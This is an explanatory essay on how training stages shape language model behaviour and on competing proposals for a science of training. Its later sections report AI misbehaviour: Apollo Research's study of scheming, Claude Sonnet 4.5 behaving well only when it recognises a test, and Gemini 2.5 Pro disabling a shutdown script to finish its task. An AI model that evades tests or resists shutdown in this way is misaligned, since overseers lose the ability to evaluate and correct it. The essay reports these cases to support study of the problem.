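# The Science of How AI Behaviour Develops During Training

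## How a language model is trained and where its behaviour comes from

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers choose an architecture, a body of data and an objective. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights, which start out random, in small steps until the outputs score well on that objective. Researchers who study how AI behaviour develops during training want to know when a habit such as flattering the user first appears, which data or which stage produced it, and whether anyone could have predicted it.

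Developers can measure a finished model's behaviour in great detail, but they can seldom explain why their training pipeline (the full sequence of stages, data, objectives and settings) produced it. Most companies publish little about their pipelines, so the best example to follow is a model whose developers published nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models built at the Allen Institute for AI and released with their data, code and intermediate weights. The smaller size has 7 billion weights. The models go through the usual training stages, in much the same sequence as the open model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

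### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model receives real text and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, the number that training reduces, is the average penalty over N tokens:

L(w) = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}; w)

Here w stands for the weights and x_t for the token at position t. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the penalty grows as the probability shrinks. To reduce the loss, the procedure computes its gradient, a list showing how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose, and moves every weight the opposite way:

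w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

In gradient descent, the learning rate η sets the size of each step. One step can be worked out by hand for a toy model with a single weight w and two possible next tokens, "mat" and "moon", where the probability of "mat" is 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0, each token has probability 0.5. The actual next token is "mat", so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693, and the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. With η = 0.1, the weight moves to 0.05, the probability of "mat" rises to 0.512 and the loss falls to 0.668.

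Training the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 took well over a million such steps, though developers use refinements of the plain rule. Each step used an average over about 4 million tokens, and the learning rate peaked at 0.0003. The text came to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, academic papers and code. Two shorter stretches of training on the same next-token task followed. The first, called "midtraining", used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The second used 50 billion tokens that included many long documents.

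The pretraining loss measures only how well the model predicts text, not whether the text is honest or helpful. A model that has only been pretrained may therefore continue a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. But pretraining and assistant training are less separate than their names suggest. The Olmo team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data, so the model was trained on examples of assistant-like behaviour before it was trained as an assistant.

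### Post-training

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same next-token loss, but the text now consists of prompts with suitable responses. The "Think" version of the small Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, trained on about 2.27 million examples. About 90,000 of them concerned safety, and 290 taught the model facts about its own identity. Other language models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the responses, so part of this model's manner comes from those models.

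Preference training works on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation, whose standard loss for a pair is

−log σ(β [Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected])

where Δ is the change in a response's log-probability since the stage began, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap matters: training pushes the preferred response up relative to the rejected one. No person judged the 200,000 pairs for the Think model. The team took the preferred response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a tiny relative with 0.6 billion weights.

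Training data alone is not enough to predict a model's behaviour, because the effect of a text depends on the training objective as well as on what the text contains. In one experiment, a development version of a model averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. More supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred responses lowered the average to 64.5, while preference training that contrasted those responses with worse ones raised it to 72.9.

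In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own attempts and a grader scores them. For mathematics, Olmo's grader gives 1 if the answer matches a reference and 0 if it does not; for open-ended chat, another language model gives a score between 0 and 1. Each attempt then receives an "advantage", its reward minus the average reward of all attempts at the same prompt:

A_i = r_i − mean(r)

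Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and the tokens in the failed attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. For this reason, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), which used 16 attempts at each of 256 prompts per step, kept only prompts with both successes and failures.

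A grader of this kind scores only the result, so a correct answer reached by a lucky guess earns the same score as one reached by sound reasoning. A model's behaviour may therefore come to depend on what it believes its grader rewards, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tries to measure how much.

Different training stages can change the same behaviour in opposite directions. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the small Olmo 3 Think scored 77.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 75.9 after preference training and 88.2 after reinforcement learning, which included about 30,000 prompts with automatic checks for this kind of instruction. Earlier stages also affect the results of later ones. *Priming Base Models* compared two reinforcement learning runs that used the same prompts in the same order and differed only in their starting model. The run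 that started from a midtrained model broke the required output format in 0.03% of attempts, compared with 0.34% for the other run.

### Checkpoints, seeds and trait rates

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training. With a series of them, a researcher can ask the model the same questions at each stage. The Pythia models, an older open suite made for this research, have 154 checkpoints per run. The first was saved before training, the next ones at updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest every thousand updates up to 143,000. Researchers can also train copies of the same checkpoint in different ways. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints from a single family tree, including some that went from pretraining straight to reinforcement learning. Some released checkpoints don't come from a single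 point in one run. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning checkpoint for the Think model is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates.

The random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing the seed barely affects the loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five small models that differed in both starting weights and data order had final losses with a standard deviation of about 0.008. Seeds have more effect on individual answers. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained Pythia models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar across seeds, but the models agreed only moderately on which answers to give, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their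 largest model had 410 million weights, and this disagreement may shrink with size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models became more similar again late in training, while those of the smallest never did. Even so, a behaviour seen in only one run may be due to that run's seed.

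Researchers need to measure a behaviour numerically to follow it across checkpoints or seeds. A trait is a behavioural tendency that can be scored on a model's outputs, and the trait rate is the share of outputs that show it on a stated set of inputs. Some traits, such as a favourite animal, are easy to count. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) asks a model for its favourite animal in one word and counts the answers that name the target. A trait such as talking like a pirate requires a second model to judge the outputs.

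*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) shows why rates should be reported with their counts. Its experimenters passed an owl-related trait down three chains of models. In the first generation, 100 of 180 outputs (56%) showed the trait, and by the tenth, 38 of 180 (21%) did. The original model showed it in none of 300 outputs, so its rate is between 0 and 1.3% with 95% confidence. The inputs matter too, because in the tenth generation the outputs with the trait came from only six to nine of the twenty prompts, depending on the chain.

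### The coin at the end of the level

Even a perfectly measured trait rate leaves a difficulty, which is clearest in a system much simpler than a language model. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent, a small network trained by reinforcement learning, starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave their agents 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agents became good at the game, but when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the right-hand end.

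The reward was correct, as it was given only for reaching the coin. But in training, "seek the coin" and "run right" led to the same spot and earned the same points, so both rules fit the training record. When several rules fit equally well, which one the network learns depends on which is easier for that network and training algorithm, and running right does not require recognising a coin.

The agent's record is also consistent with a goal of heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet the agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic had therefore learned a different stand-in for the coin than the part of the agent that chooses its moves.

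An agent can reach the coin in many of the altered levels without seeking it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, found that a standard agent still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a policy of random rightward moves and jumps got it in 55.50%. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. "Run right" may still not be the whole rule, since Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that ignored the coin would.

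The problem is easy to fix once someone has identified it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which reproduced it, found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But someone had to notice that the coin was always at the right-hand end. It is harder to list the goals a language model might have learned. "Give true answers" and "give answers that the grader takes to be true" fit the training data equally well wherever the grader makes no mistakes, and good behaviour on familiar inputs does not show which of them the model learned.

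### Three questions about one behaviour

What a model does, how training led it to do that, and what mechanism inside it now produces the behaviour are separate questions, though people often treat an answer to one as an answer to another. The coin agent, for example, runs right, and it learned to do so because the coin never moved in training. These two facts don't explain what computation turns the picture on the screen into a rightward move.

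*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic study. Behavioural study treats the model as a black box and looks at its outputs for a finite set of inputs, while mechanistic study examines the activity and weights that produce those outputs. Two models can behave identically but compute their answers in different ways. A trait can also remain detectable inside a model when most of its outputs no longer show it, as in the tenth generation of the owl experiment, where a probe of the network's internal activity detected the trait on every prompt. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes asking why a model did something on a given input from asking why it developed that behaviour. The paper emphasises the latter question as part of a wider argument about the standards a theory of training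 must meet.

Naomi Saphra, a co-author of both papers, argues that a model's training history helps to identify the mechanism. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she gave the example of image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to a single class of picture, such as cats. When researchers stopped these neurons from forming during training, performance improved. The neurons were vestigial, like a tailbone, though they would seem essential to anyone who looked only at the finished network. Switching a neuron off in the finished network does not settle its role either, because it may interact with many other parts of the network.

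Timing offers better evidence, because a structure responsible for an ability should arise together with it. Saphra pointed to a language model trained to fill in blanks, whose handling of difficult grammar improved sharply just after a certain internal structure appeared. This is still a correlation, and Saphra had already acknowledged in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, that causal claims require interventions and that some simple claims about a finished model need no history at all. The argument is therefore a modest one, that the training record should be added to other evidence, and it is hard to dispute. But the record is difficult to obtain. Saphra told Quanta that companies rarely give outsiders intermediate checkpoints, and that it is rarer still to see more than one training run of a large model.

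## What would count as a scientific understanding of training

Even with every checkpoint of a model and several runs to compare, a researcher would need a way to tell a good explanation of the model's behaviour from a poor one. Since 2019, several groups have proposed standards for such explanations, but they disagree about what researchers should study and what would count as success.

### Four questions from the study of animals

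*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed that scientists study AI systems much as biologists study animals. At the time, the people who studied an AI system were mostly the people who had built it, and they often only checked how well it did its intended job. Few had training in the experimental methods of the behavioural sciences.

The proposal borrows a classification from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the scientific study of animal behaviour. He distinguished four questions one can ask about any behaviour, such as a bird's song.

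| Question | For a bird's song | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What triggers and produces the song now? | Which inputs and computations produce the behaviour now? |
| Development | How did this bird acquire the song? | How did design choices, training data and the system's own experience lead to the behaviour? |
| Function | How does singing help the bird to survive and breed? | What do users or companies gain from the behaviour that keeps it common? |
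| Evolution | How did the species come to sing? | Which earlier systems, code and data does the behaviour descend from? |

The answers are compatible. A bird sings as it does because it learned the song and because its species evolved to sing, and a full explanation includes both. For AI systems, answering the questions of function and evolution requires looking beyond a single training run. A social media company whose ranking algorithm does not maximise engagement may lose out to one whose algorithm does, so attention-holding behaviour can spread even if nobody intends it to. Olmo 3 is an example of descent, because other language models wrote many of the responses it trained on.

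Tinbergen's classification keeps the questions apart, but it provides no test of whether an answer is right.

### Repairing models after training

Biderman and colleagues ask for more than a classification. They complain that developers "fix it in post", a film-making phrase for leaving problems that arise on set for the editors to solve. When developers find an unwanted behaviour in a finished model, they usually ask what further fine-tuning would remove it and seldom ask why training produced it.

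The main example is DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. When users asked for a picture of a "CEO", it produced mostly white men. OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. The pictures became more varied, but the model still associated chief executives with white men. Google had a similar problem when its photo service classified Black users as apes. After years of failed repairs, Google stopped the service from recognising primates at all.

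DALL-E 2 is an extreme case because OpenAI changed the prompts and not the model. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but repairs made that way can also be fragile. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which further fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, and others in which users got around that training by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. These failures show that many repairs are shallow, but they don't establish that a science of training would produce deeper ones.

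### Kuhn's criteria

To say what such a science would look like, Biderman and colleagues turn to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Essential Tension* (1977), Kuhn listed five marks of a good theory, which become six if one splits consistency in two:

- Empirical accuracy: the theory makes correct predictions.
- Internal consistency: its claims do not contradict one another.
- External consistency: it agrees with other accepted theories.
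- Scope: its consequences reach beyond the observations it was built to explain.
- Simplicity: it relies on few independent assumptions.
- Fruitfulness: it reveals new phenomena, or new connections between known ones.

Most AI research does badly on these criteria because it rarely offers a theory they could apply to. It usually produces a better score or a description of a finished model instead.

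The coin agent shows how the criteria work. One explanation of its behaviour was that when several rules fit the training record, the network learns the rule that is easiest for it to learn. This explanation is simple and has wide scope, but its accuracy is harder to judge. Unless someone can measure how easy a rule is before training starts, people can call whatever rule the network learned the easiest one afterwards.

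This is why Biderman and colleagues consider predictions made in advance so important. Their example is Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth with a long enough proboscis must exist to pollinate it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. In AI, scaling laws are one well-known counterpart. Researchers use them to forecast a model's pretraining loss from its size and computing budget, but have nothing as dependable for most behaviours.

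### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose three abilities, each more demanding than the last, as signs that a science of training is making progress.

The first is to predict a property of a model before its run ends, and ideally before it begins. Research on memorisation has made some progress on this. The Pythia researchers hypothesised that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw later in training. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but two later studies with better methods did. Researchers who keep testing a hypothesis after a null result can fool themselves, so it matters that the hypothesis came first and that separate studies confirmed it. Forecasting which passages a large model will memorise from a given dataset in a given order is harder, and remains an open problem. Partly trained checkpoints of the large model predict this better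 than fully trained smaller models, but still not well enough.

The second ability is to intervene, which means noticing that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirecting it. For example, a developer might change the data before a model has firmly memorised sensitive text. Interventions can also test an explanation. Saphra described a case where a model's grammar improved just after a certain internal structure appeared. Researchers manipulated when the structure formed and confirmed that it helped cause the improvement.

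Designing a model means choosing a property in advance and building a training procedure that reliably produces it. Suppose someone wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in official labour statistics. The obvious method, using training images with the same proportions, does not work, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does.

Passing one of these tests suggests understanding but doesn't prove it. A developer could predict how often a trait appears by fitting a curve to past runs, without knowing what causes the trait. Another could train models on 500 data mixtures and keep the model that flatters users least. That developer would in a sense have designed a property, but couldn't say whether the same mixture would work for a model ten times the size. Methods that succeed without an explanation can fail when conditions change,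 so a correct prediction about a new kind of run is better evidence of understanding than another correct prediction about a familiar kind.

Biderman and colleagues call the abilities necessary signs, because a theory that predicts nothing and guides no intervention is hardly a theory. This is too strong a rule for all sciences, since astronomers understand eclipses but cannot alter them. It is more reasonable for AI, where researchers can change and repeat a training run if they can afford it. The order of difficulty is also not strict. People often find an intervention that works long before they can predict or explain much. Doctors used aspirin for over seven decades before anyone discovered how it works.

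### A physics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) hope for a theory closer to physics. They call it "learning mechanics", because training moves a network through the space of possible weights much as forces move an object through ordinary space. Researchers know the exact rule for each step and can record every weight and gradient, so on this view training is hard to understand because it is complex.

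A small example shows what such a theory can offer. Recall that a training step subtracts the learning rate η times the gradient. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients from two successive batches of equal size. Two steps then give

w − ηg₁ − ηg₂ = w − 2η · (g₁ + g₂)/2

The right-hand side is a single step with twice the learning rate on a batch twice as large. It matches the two small steps as long as the first hardly changes the gradient for the second. A developer who doubles the batch size can therefore double the learning rate, halve the number of steps and expect nearly the same run. This rule holds for plain gradient descent. For the adaptive methods that language model developers generally use, theorists have argued that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

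The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, which roughly means having more units in each layer. By studying networks of infinite width, theorists found a way to rescale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can therefore tune the rate on a small network, which takes less compute, and use the same rate for a large one.

Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble, where "humble" means that it states where it breaks down. Several of these repeat Kuhn's criteria. Simon and colleagues also want everything to follow from first principles, whereas Biderman and colleagues would accept a less exact theory, like that of natural selection. One test that Simon and colleagues call decisive is whether the theory can calculate the exponents in scaling laws, which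 set how quickly the loss falls as models and data grow. Researchers can now find these exponents only by fitting them to finished runs. This is one of ten problems that Simon and colleagues expect such a theory to solve within a decade.

None of the ten is about when a model will lie or flatter. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and they place learning mechanics furthest from psychology. *Quick Paper Review* (2026), a sympathetic but sceptical response, argues that the case for some theory emerging is stronger than the case for that theory being broad or useful. It describes hyperparameter scaling, as in the width example, as the one notable practical success, and says that people could have found those rules by experiment or with simple toy models. It also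 notes that learning mechanics does not aim to explain the algorithm that any particular network has learned.

### The close study of single models

In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) argue for studying particular networks. They complain that researchers compete to beat a benchmark and lose interest in a model once a newer one scores higher, even if millions of people still use the old one. A good score can also hide a bad method. Some models that did very well at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays were often picking up signs of the particular hospital, such as medical devices in the picture.

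For a better approach, Biecek and colleagues look to neuroscience and the patient known as H.M., whom Brenda Milner studied for over fifty years. That single case revealed the part the hippocampus plays in forming memories, which an average over many different patients could have obscured. Their programme has four parts:

- Verify: does the model work reliably where people will use it?
- Explore: what computations produce its behaviour?
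- Steer: how can someone change that behaviour without retraining?
- Refine: how does training or adapting the model affect what it does?

Only the last is directly about training. Biecek and colleagues also propose catalogues of datasets and models, and a shared repository where each entry records one finding about one version of a model, with the material needed to reproduce it. They acknowledge that most of these pieces already exist, and their contribution is an argument for bringing them together. They credit Rahwan and colleagues with the idea of studying AI systems as subjects in their own right.

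Biderman and colleagues disagree, warning that a detail found in one model may be an accident of its random seed or data. H.M. taught neuroscientists about other people because human brains share an anatomy, but models may not be alike in the same way. One study that Biderman and colleagues cite found that the broad mechanisms for a task stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes while the particular neurons involved kept changing. In other settings, even the broad mechanisms differ. Biecek and colleagues accept that single cases suggest hypotheses and that group studies test how general they are, which removes most of the conflict. Group studies are still hard to do, because few people can afford a group of large models.

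Suppose a company finds that its new model flatters users. Biecek and colleagues would want a reliable account of when this version flatters and what inside it is responsible, which others could then check on related models. Biderman and colleagues would want someone to have predicted the flattery from the training pipeline, and to be able to change the pipeline so that the next model flatters less. Simon and colleagues would try to supply laws of learning that an explanation could build on, and would leave the study of flattery itself to others.

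### Why Apollo Research changed its priorities

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for "scheming" (secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), reached a similar view from practical experience. Its *We Need a Science of Scheming* (January 2026) argued that tests can find scheming in existing models, but each instance may have several causes. Larger-scale training might weaken some of these causes and strengthen others, and testing today's model does not show which.

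By May, Apollo Research had changed its agenda to put the study of whether and how scheming will arise in future systems ahead of testing, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). It explained why tests now come second: "They cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." Its two central questions were whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Its researchers were studying whether misalignment gets worse as reinforcement learning moves to longer tasks.

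Both questions ask for predictions, the first of the three abilities above. Apollo Research expects aligning future models to be much harder than aligning current ones, but it has not yet tested this forecast in its new programme. It also continues to test models, because it needs results from many of them to separate recurring patterns from the quirks of a single system. In the autumn, it published proposals for evaluators to work inside AI companies with deep, lasting access.

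### Can engineers do without a theory?

Developers have built today's language models largely by trial and error, and Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Biderman and colleagues argue that developers still need a theory because trial and error gives them no way to foresee failures, and success at one scale offers limited guidance at the next.

This reply is more convincing for traits than for abilities. If a change makes a model worse at mathematics, its test score drops, but a bad trait goes unnoticed if no test covers it. The coin agents, for example, looked excellent until someone moved the coin. But a theory would help only if it gave a warning that trial and error did not, and no existing theory does this reliably for traits such as flattery.

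### Are networks too complex?

Other critics think that networks are too complicated, or training too random, for any theory to capture. Biderman and colleagues answer that theories of AI may well be approximate and limited to one domain, but that thermodynamics and genetics also find regularities in random processes. Simon and colleagues add that a theory of one part of training can be useful without a theory of the whole model. They answer the complaint that researchers have been looking for decades by saying that large, successful networks are recent and that most sciences took decades to develop.

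These answers establish that some properties of training follow laws, but it is less clear whether traits do. In a comment below *Quick Paper Review*, a reader makes a comparison with physics, where nearly any substance can behave like a gas, but the point at which a piece of metal fractures can depend on the details of that piece. The loss seems to be like the gas. If a trait is more like the fracture, a theory could at best give the odds that a run will produce it.

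### Could AI do the research?

A newer objection is that AI systems could run the experiments and find the patterns themselves, even if people cannot follow the results. Biderman and colleagues reply that this confuses better models with better understanding. If the research becomes a black box too, developers get new models faster but know no more than before about how those models fail.

Simon and colleagues offer three replies: theory is already useful, breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI, and people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. *Quick Paper Review* finds this response weaker than the paper's answers to other objections, largely because of doubts about how useful the theory is now. The second reply is also a forecast about what AI will be unable to do alone, which makes it a risky basis for the argument. The reply about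 oversight is stronger. People could test an AI-made theory by its predictions without following how the AI arrived at it, as long as they could choose and run the tests themselves. But they would have little basis for judging the theory in situations they could not test, including some of those that matter most for safety.

### Can safety wait?

The last objection is that a scientific understanding may take too long to reach. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team wrote that "basic science without clear milestones feels like fumbling in the dark". It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on today's models.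 It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, but thinks artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive in two to five.

Its main example is Anthropic's testing of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. The method was useful even though they understood little of what was happening inside the model. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concluded that a simple technique had beaten more complex ones.

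The same example can support the other side. The team acknowledges in a footnote that the direction might also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour it seemed to uncover. The team doubts that this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing more about what the direction represents.

The two camps are closer on method than they seem. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity. It says it learned far more by testing predictions, an approach Biderman and colleagues would approve of. One prediction was that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with out-of-distribution inputs, which turned out to be largely false.

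They differ on what needs explaining. In another of the team's cases, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they made clear in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, it always complied. This explained the finished model's behaviour with little effort and without any training history, but it left open why training had produced a model that sometimes put the task first, and whether the next model would do the same.

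Others thought the team had given up too much. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published a few days later, argued that fully understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to find out what is really going on in it. A commenter on the team's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. The team accepts that undirected research may lead to the largest breakthroughs and that some researchers should do it, but claims that too many already do. This is a judgement about where the next researcher should go, and it is hard for outsiders to check.

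Biderman and colleagues agree that developers often need quick repairs and cannot wait for a theory. They want a science of training to supplement those repairs, and they argue that it would be useful long before it was complete, because even one reliable forecast can prevent a failed run, and changing training at the right time can keep a harmful behaviour from developing.

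## Released checkpoints, repeated runs and controlled experiments

Researchers need training runs to test an explanation of how training shapes behaviour. They can compare checkpoints from a single run to see when a behaviour changes. With more computing power, they can also repeat the run with new random seeds, retrain with one part of the setup changed, or build a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known trait.

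### Following a single run

Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe its latest version and a published charter of principles for its behaviour. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports how well the 8-billion-weight model followed the charter after each stage of post-training. The score, a win rate adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage, was 33 after supervised fine-tuning, 34 after reinforcement learning, 57 after preference training and 67 after a last stage aimed at the charter.

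The checkpoints show at which stage the improvement happened, but not why. Preference training introduced new data and a new objective at the same time, and it started from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. To find out whether the reinforcement learning mattered, someone would have to repeat the rest of the training without it.

The spacing of checkpoints also limits what researchers can see. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested when models begin to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". In the Pythia models, this began within the first 100 million tokens, or about 48 training steps, a period for which Pythia has seven checkpoints. Olmo 3 has no public checkpoints that early, so researchers can't look for the same change there.

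A public series of checkpoints may not come from one continuous run. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The two larger OLMo 2 models in the study are merges of several midtraining runs with different data orders, so the researchers had to pick one run to represent the series. For the smallest model, the last midtraining checkpoint did not match the released one, and the researchers think this may have affected scores at the start of post-training. A sudden change between two checkpoints can therefore come from how the developers assembled the release.

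### What the public suites contain

| Models | Sizes (weights) | Pretraining checkpoints | Training data | Post-training checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight main sizes, 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per run, closely spaced at the start, then every 1,000 steps | Public, with the exact order | None |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Numbered steps from pretraining, midtraining and long-document training | Public, with code to repeat the runs | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning |
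| Apertus 1.5 | 8 and 70 billion | Major intermediate checkpoints | Public, with training code | One for each main stage |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 118, one every 40,000 steps, plus 10 from long-document training | Public datasets, with the mixing proportions | One for each step of the recipe |
| Hubble | 1 and 8 billion | Intermediate checkpoints up to step 48,000 or 238,500 | Public, with a fixed order | None |

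*Pythia* is still the best record of early pretraining. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained every model size on the same text in the same order, so a difference between a small model and a large one cannot come from the data. They also trained a second model of each size on a version of the text with near-duplicates removed. But the models were trained on only about 300 billion tokens and had no assistant training.

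Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on over 11 trillion tokens, but its checkpoints are much further apart. According to the company's *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints*, successive pretraining checkpoints are separated by 94.4 billion tokens, nearly a third of a Pythia model's entire training run. The post-training checkpoints include a "soup", which is an average of several models' weights.

Olmo 3 and Apertus are better suited to questions about post-training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) offers checkpoints of *Olmo 3 7B Instruct* from different steps within a stage as well as from its end. Apertus 1.5 mainly offers checkpoints from different stages. Its developers made it by continuing to train the version 1.0 models, which had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens.

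When the data and code are public, outsiders can sometimes make a missing checkpoint themselves. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* repeated the first 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning, with the original data in the original order, and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps to trace when the large Olmo 3 starts to write in its reasoning that it may be taking a test.

### Changing one ingredient

To learn what caused a behaviour, researchers can train two models that differ in one respect and compare them. They don't always need to train both from the start. Biderman and colleagues went back to Pythia checkpoints with 7% or 21% of training left, made most of the pronouns in the remaining text feminine, and finished the runs again. This reduced gender bias on the benchmark they were targeting. The original run was a good control because it was identical up to the point where the text changed.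 The same change made at the start of training might have had a different effect.

To test a change at the very start of training, researchers have to repeat the whole run. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tested whether a model learns language better if it first trains on formal logic. They compared four models of 254 million weights, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. One started from random weights. The other three had each first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of either logical derivations, simple algorithms such as sorting, or nested brackets. On 17 language tasks, the logic model finished at 87.4% and the model without initial training at 77.3%.

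Of the other two models, the algorithm model scored 76.8% and the bracket model 80.3%, so extra training alone did not explain the gap. However, the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of the three prepared models had reached 80%. This favours the prepared models, because it drops any task on which only the unprepared model did well. The half-point difference between the algorithm model and the unprepared one is too small to interpret without repeated runs.

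*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) runs many small experiments within a single training run to study what makes a model memorise a text. In an ordinary model, it is hard to tell whether a sentence was memorised because it was simple or because it was repeated. The researchers therefore took book passages, invented biographies and test questions, and randomly assigned each to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. They trained models of two sizes on either 100 or 500 billion tokens of text, and for every model with insertions they trained a matching one without them. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token training set.

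The number of times each passage appeared was chosen at random, so differences in memorisation between the groups must come from repetition. The same number of repetitions led to weaker memorisation in the larger training set. Wei and colleagues also trained six smaller models with the passages inserted during only part of the run. The finished model had not memorised passages inserted only in the first quarter. Memorisation was stronger when all the insertions came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout the run.

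This works well for memorisation because one run can include thousands of passages, and each leaves its own trace. But flattery is a tendency of the whole model, so a run with more flattering text in its data provides only one observation of that text's effect.

### Building a model with a known trait

The Hubble models are also model organisms of a sort, because their makers know exactly which inserted texts each one saw and how often. Researchers can therefore use them to test methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. Earlier tests often compared texts that also differed in other ways, such as their date, so a method could succeed by picking up on those differences. Hubble's makers avoided this problem by choosing at random which texts to insert and which to leave out. On the largest model, Wei and colleagues found that standard detection methods did better the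 more often a text had appeared.

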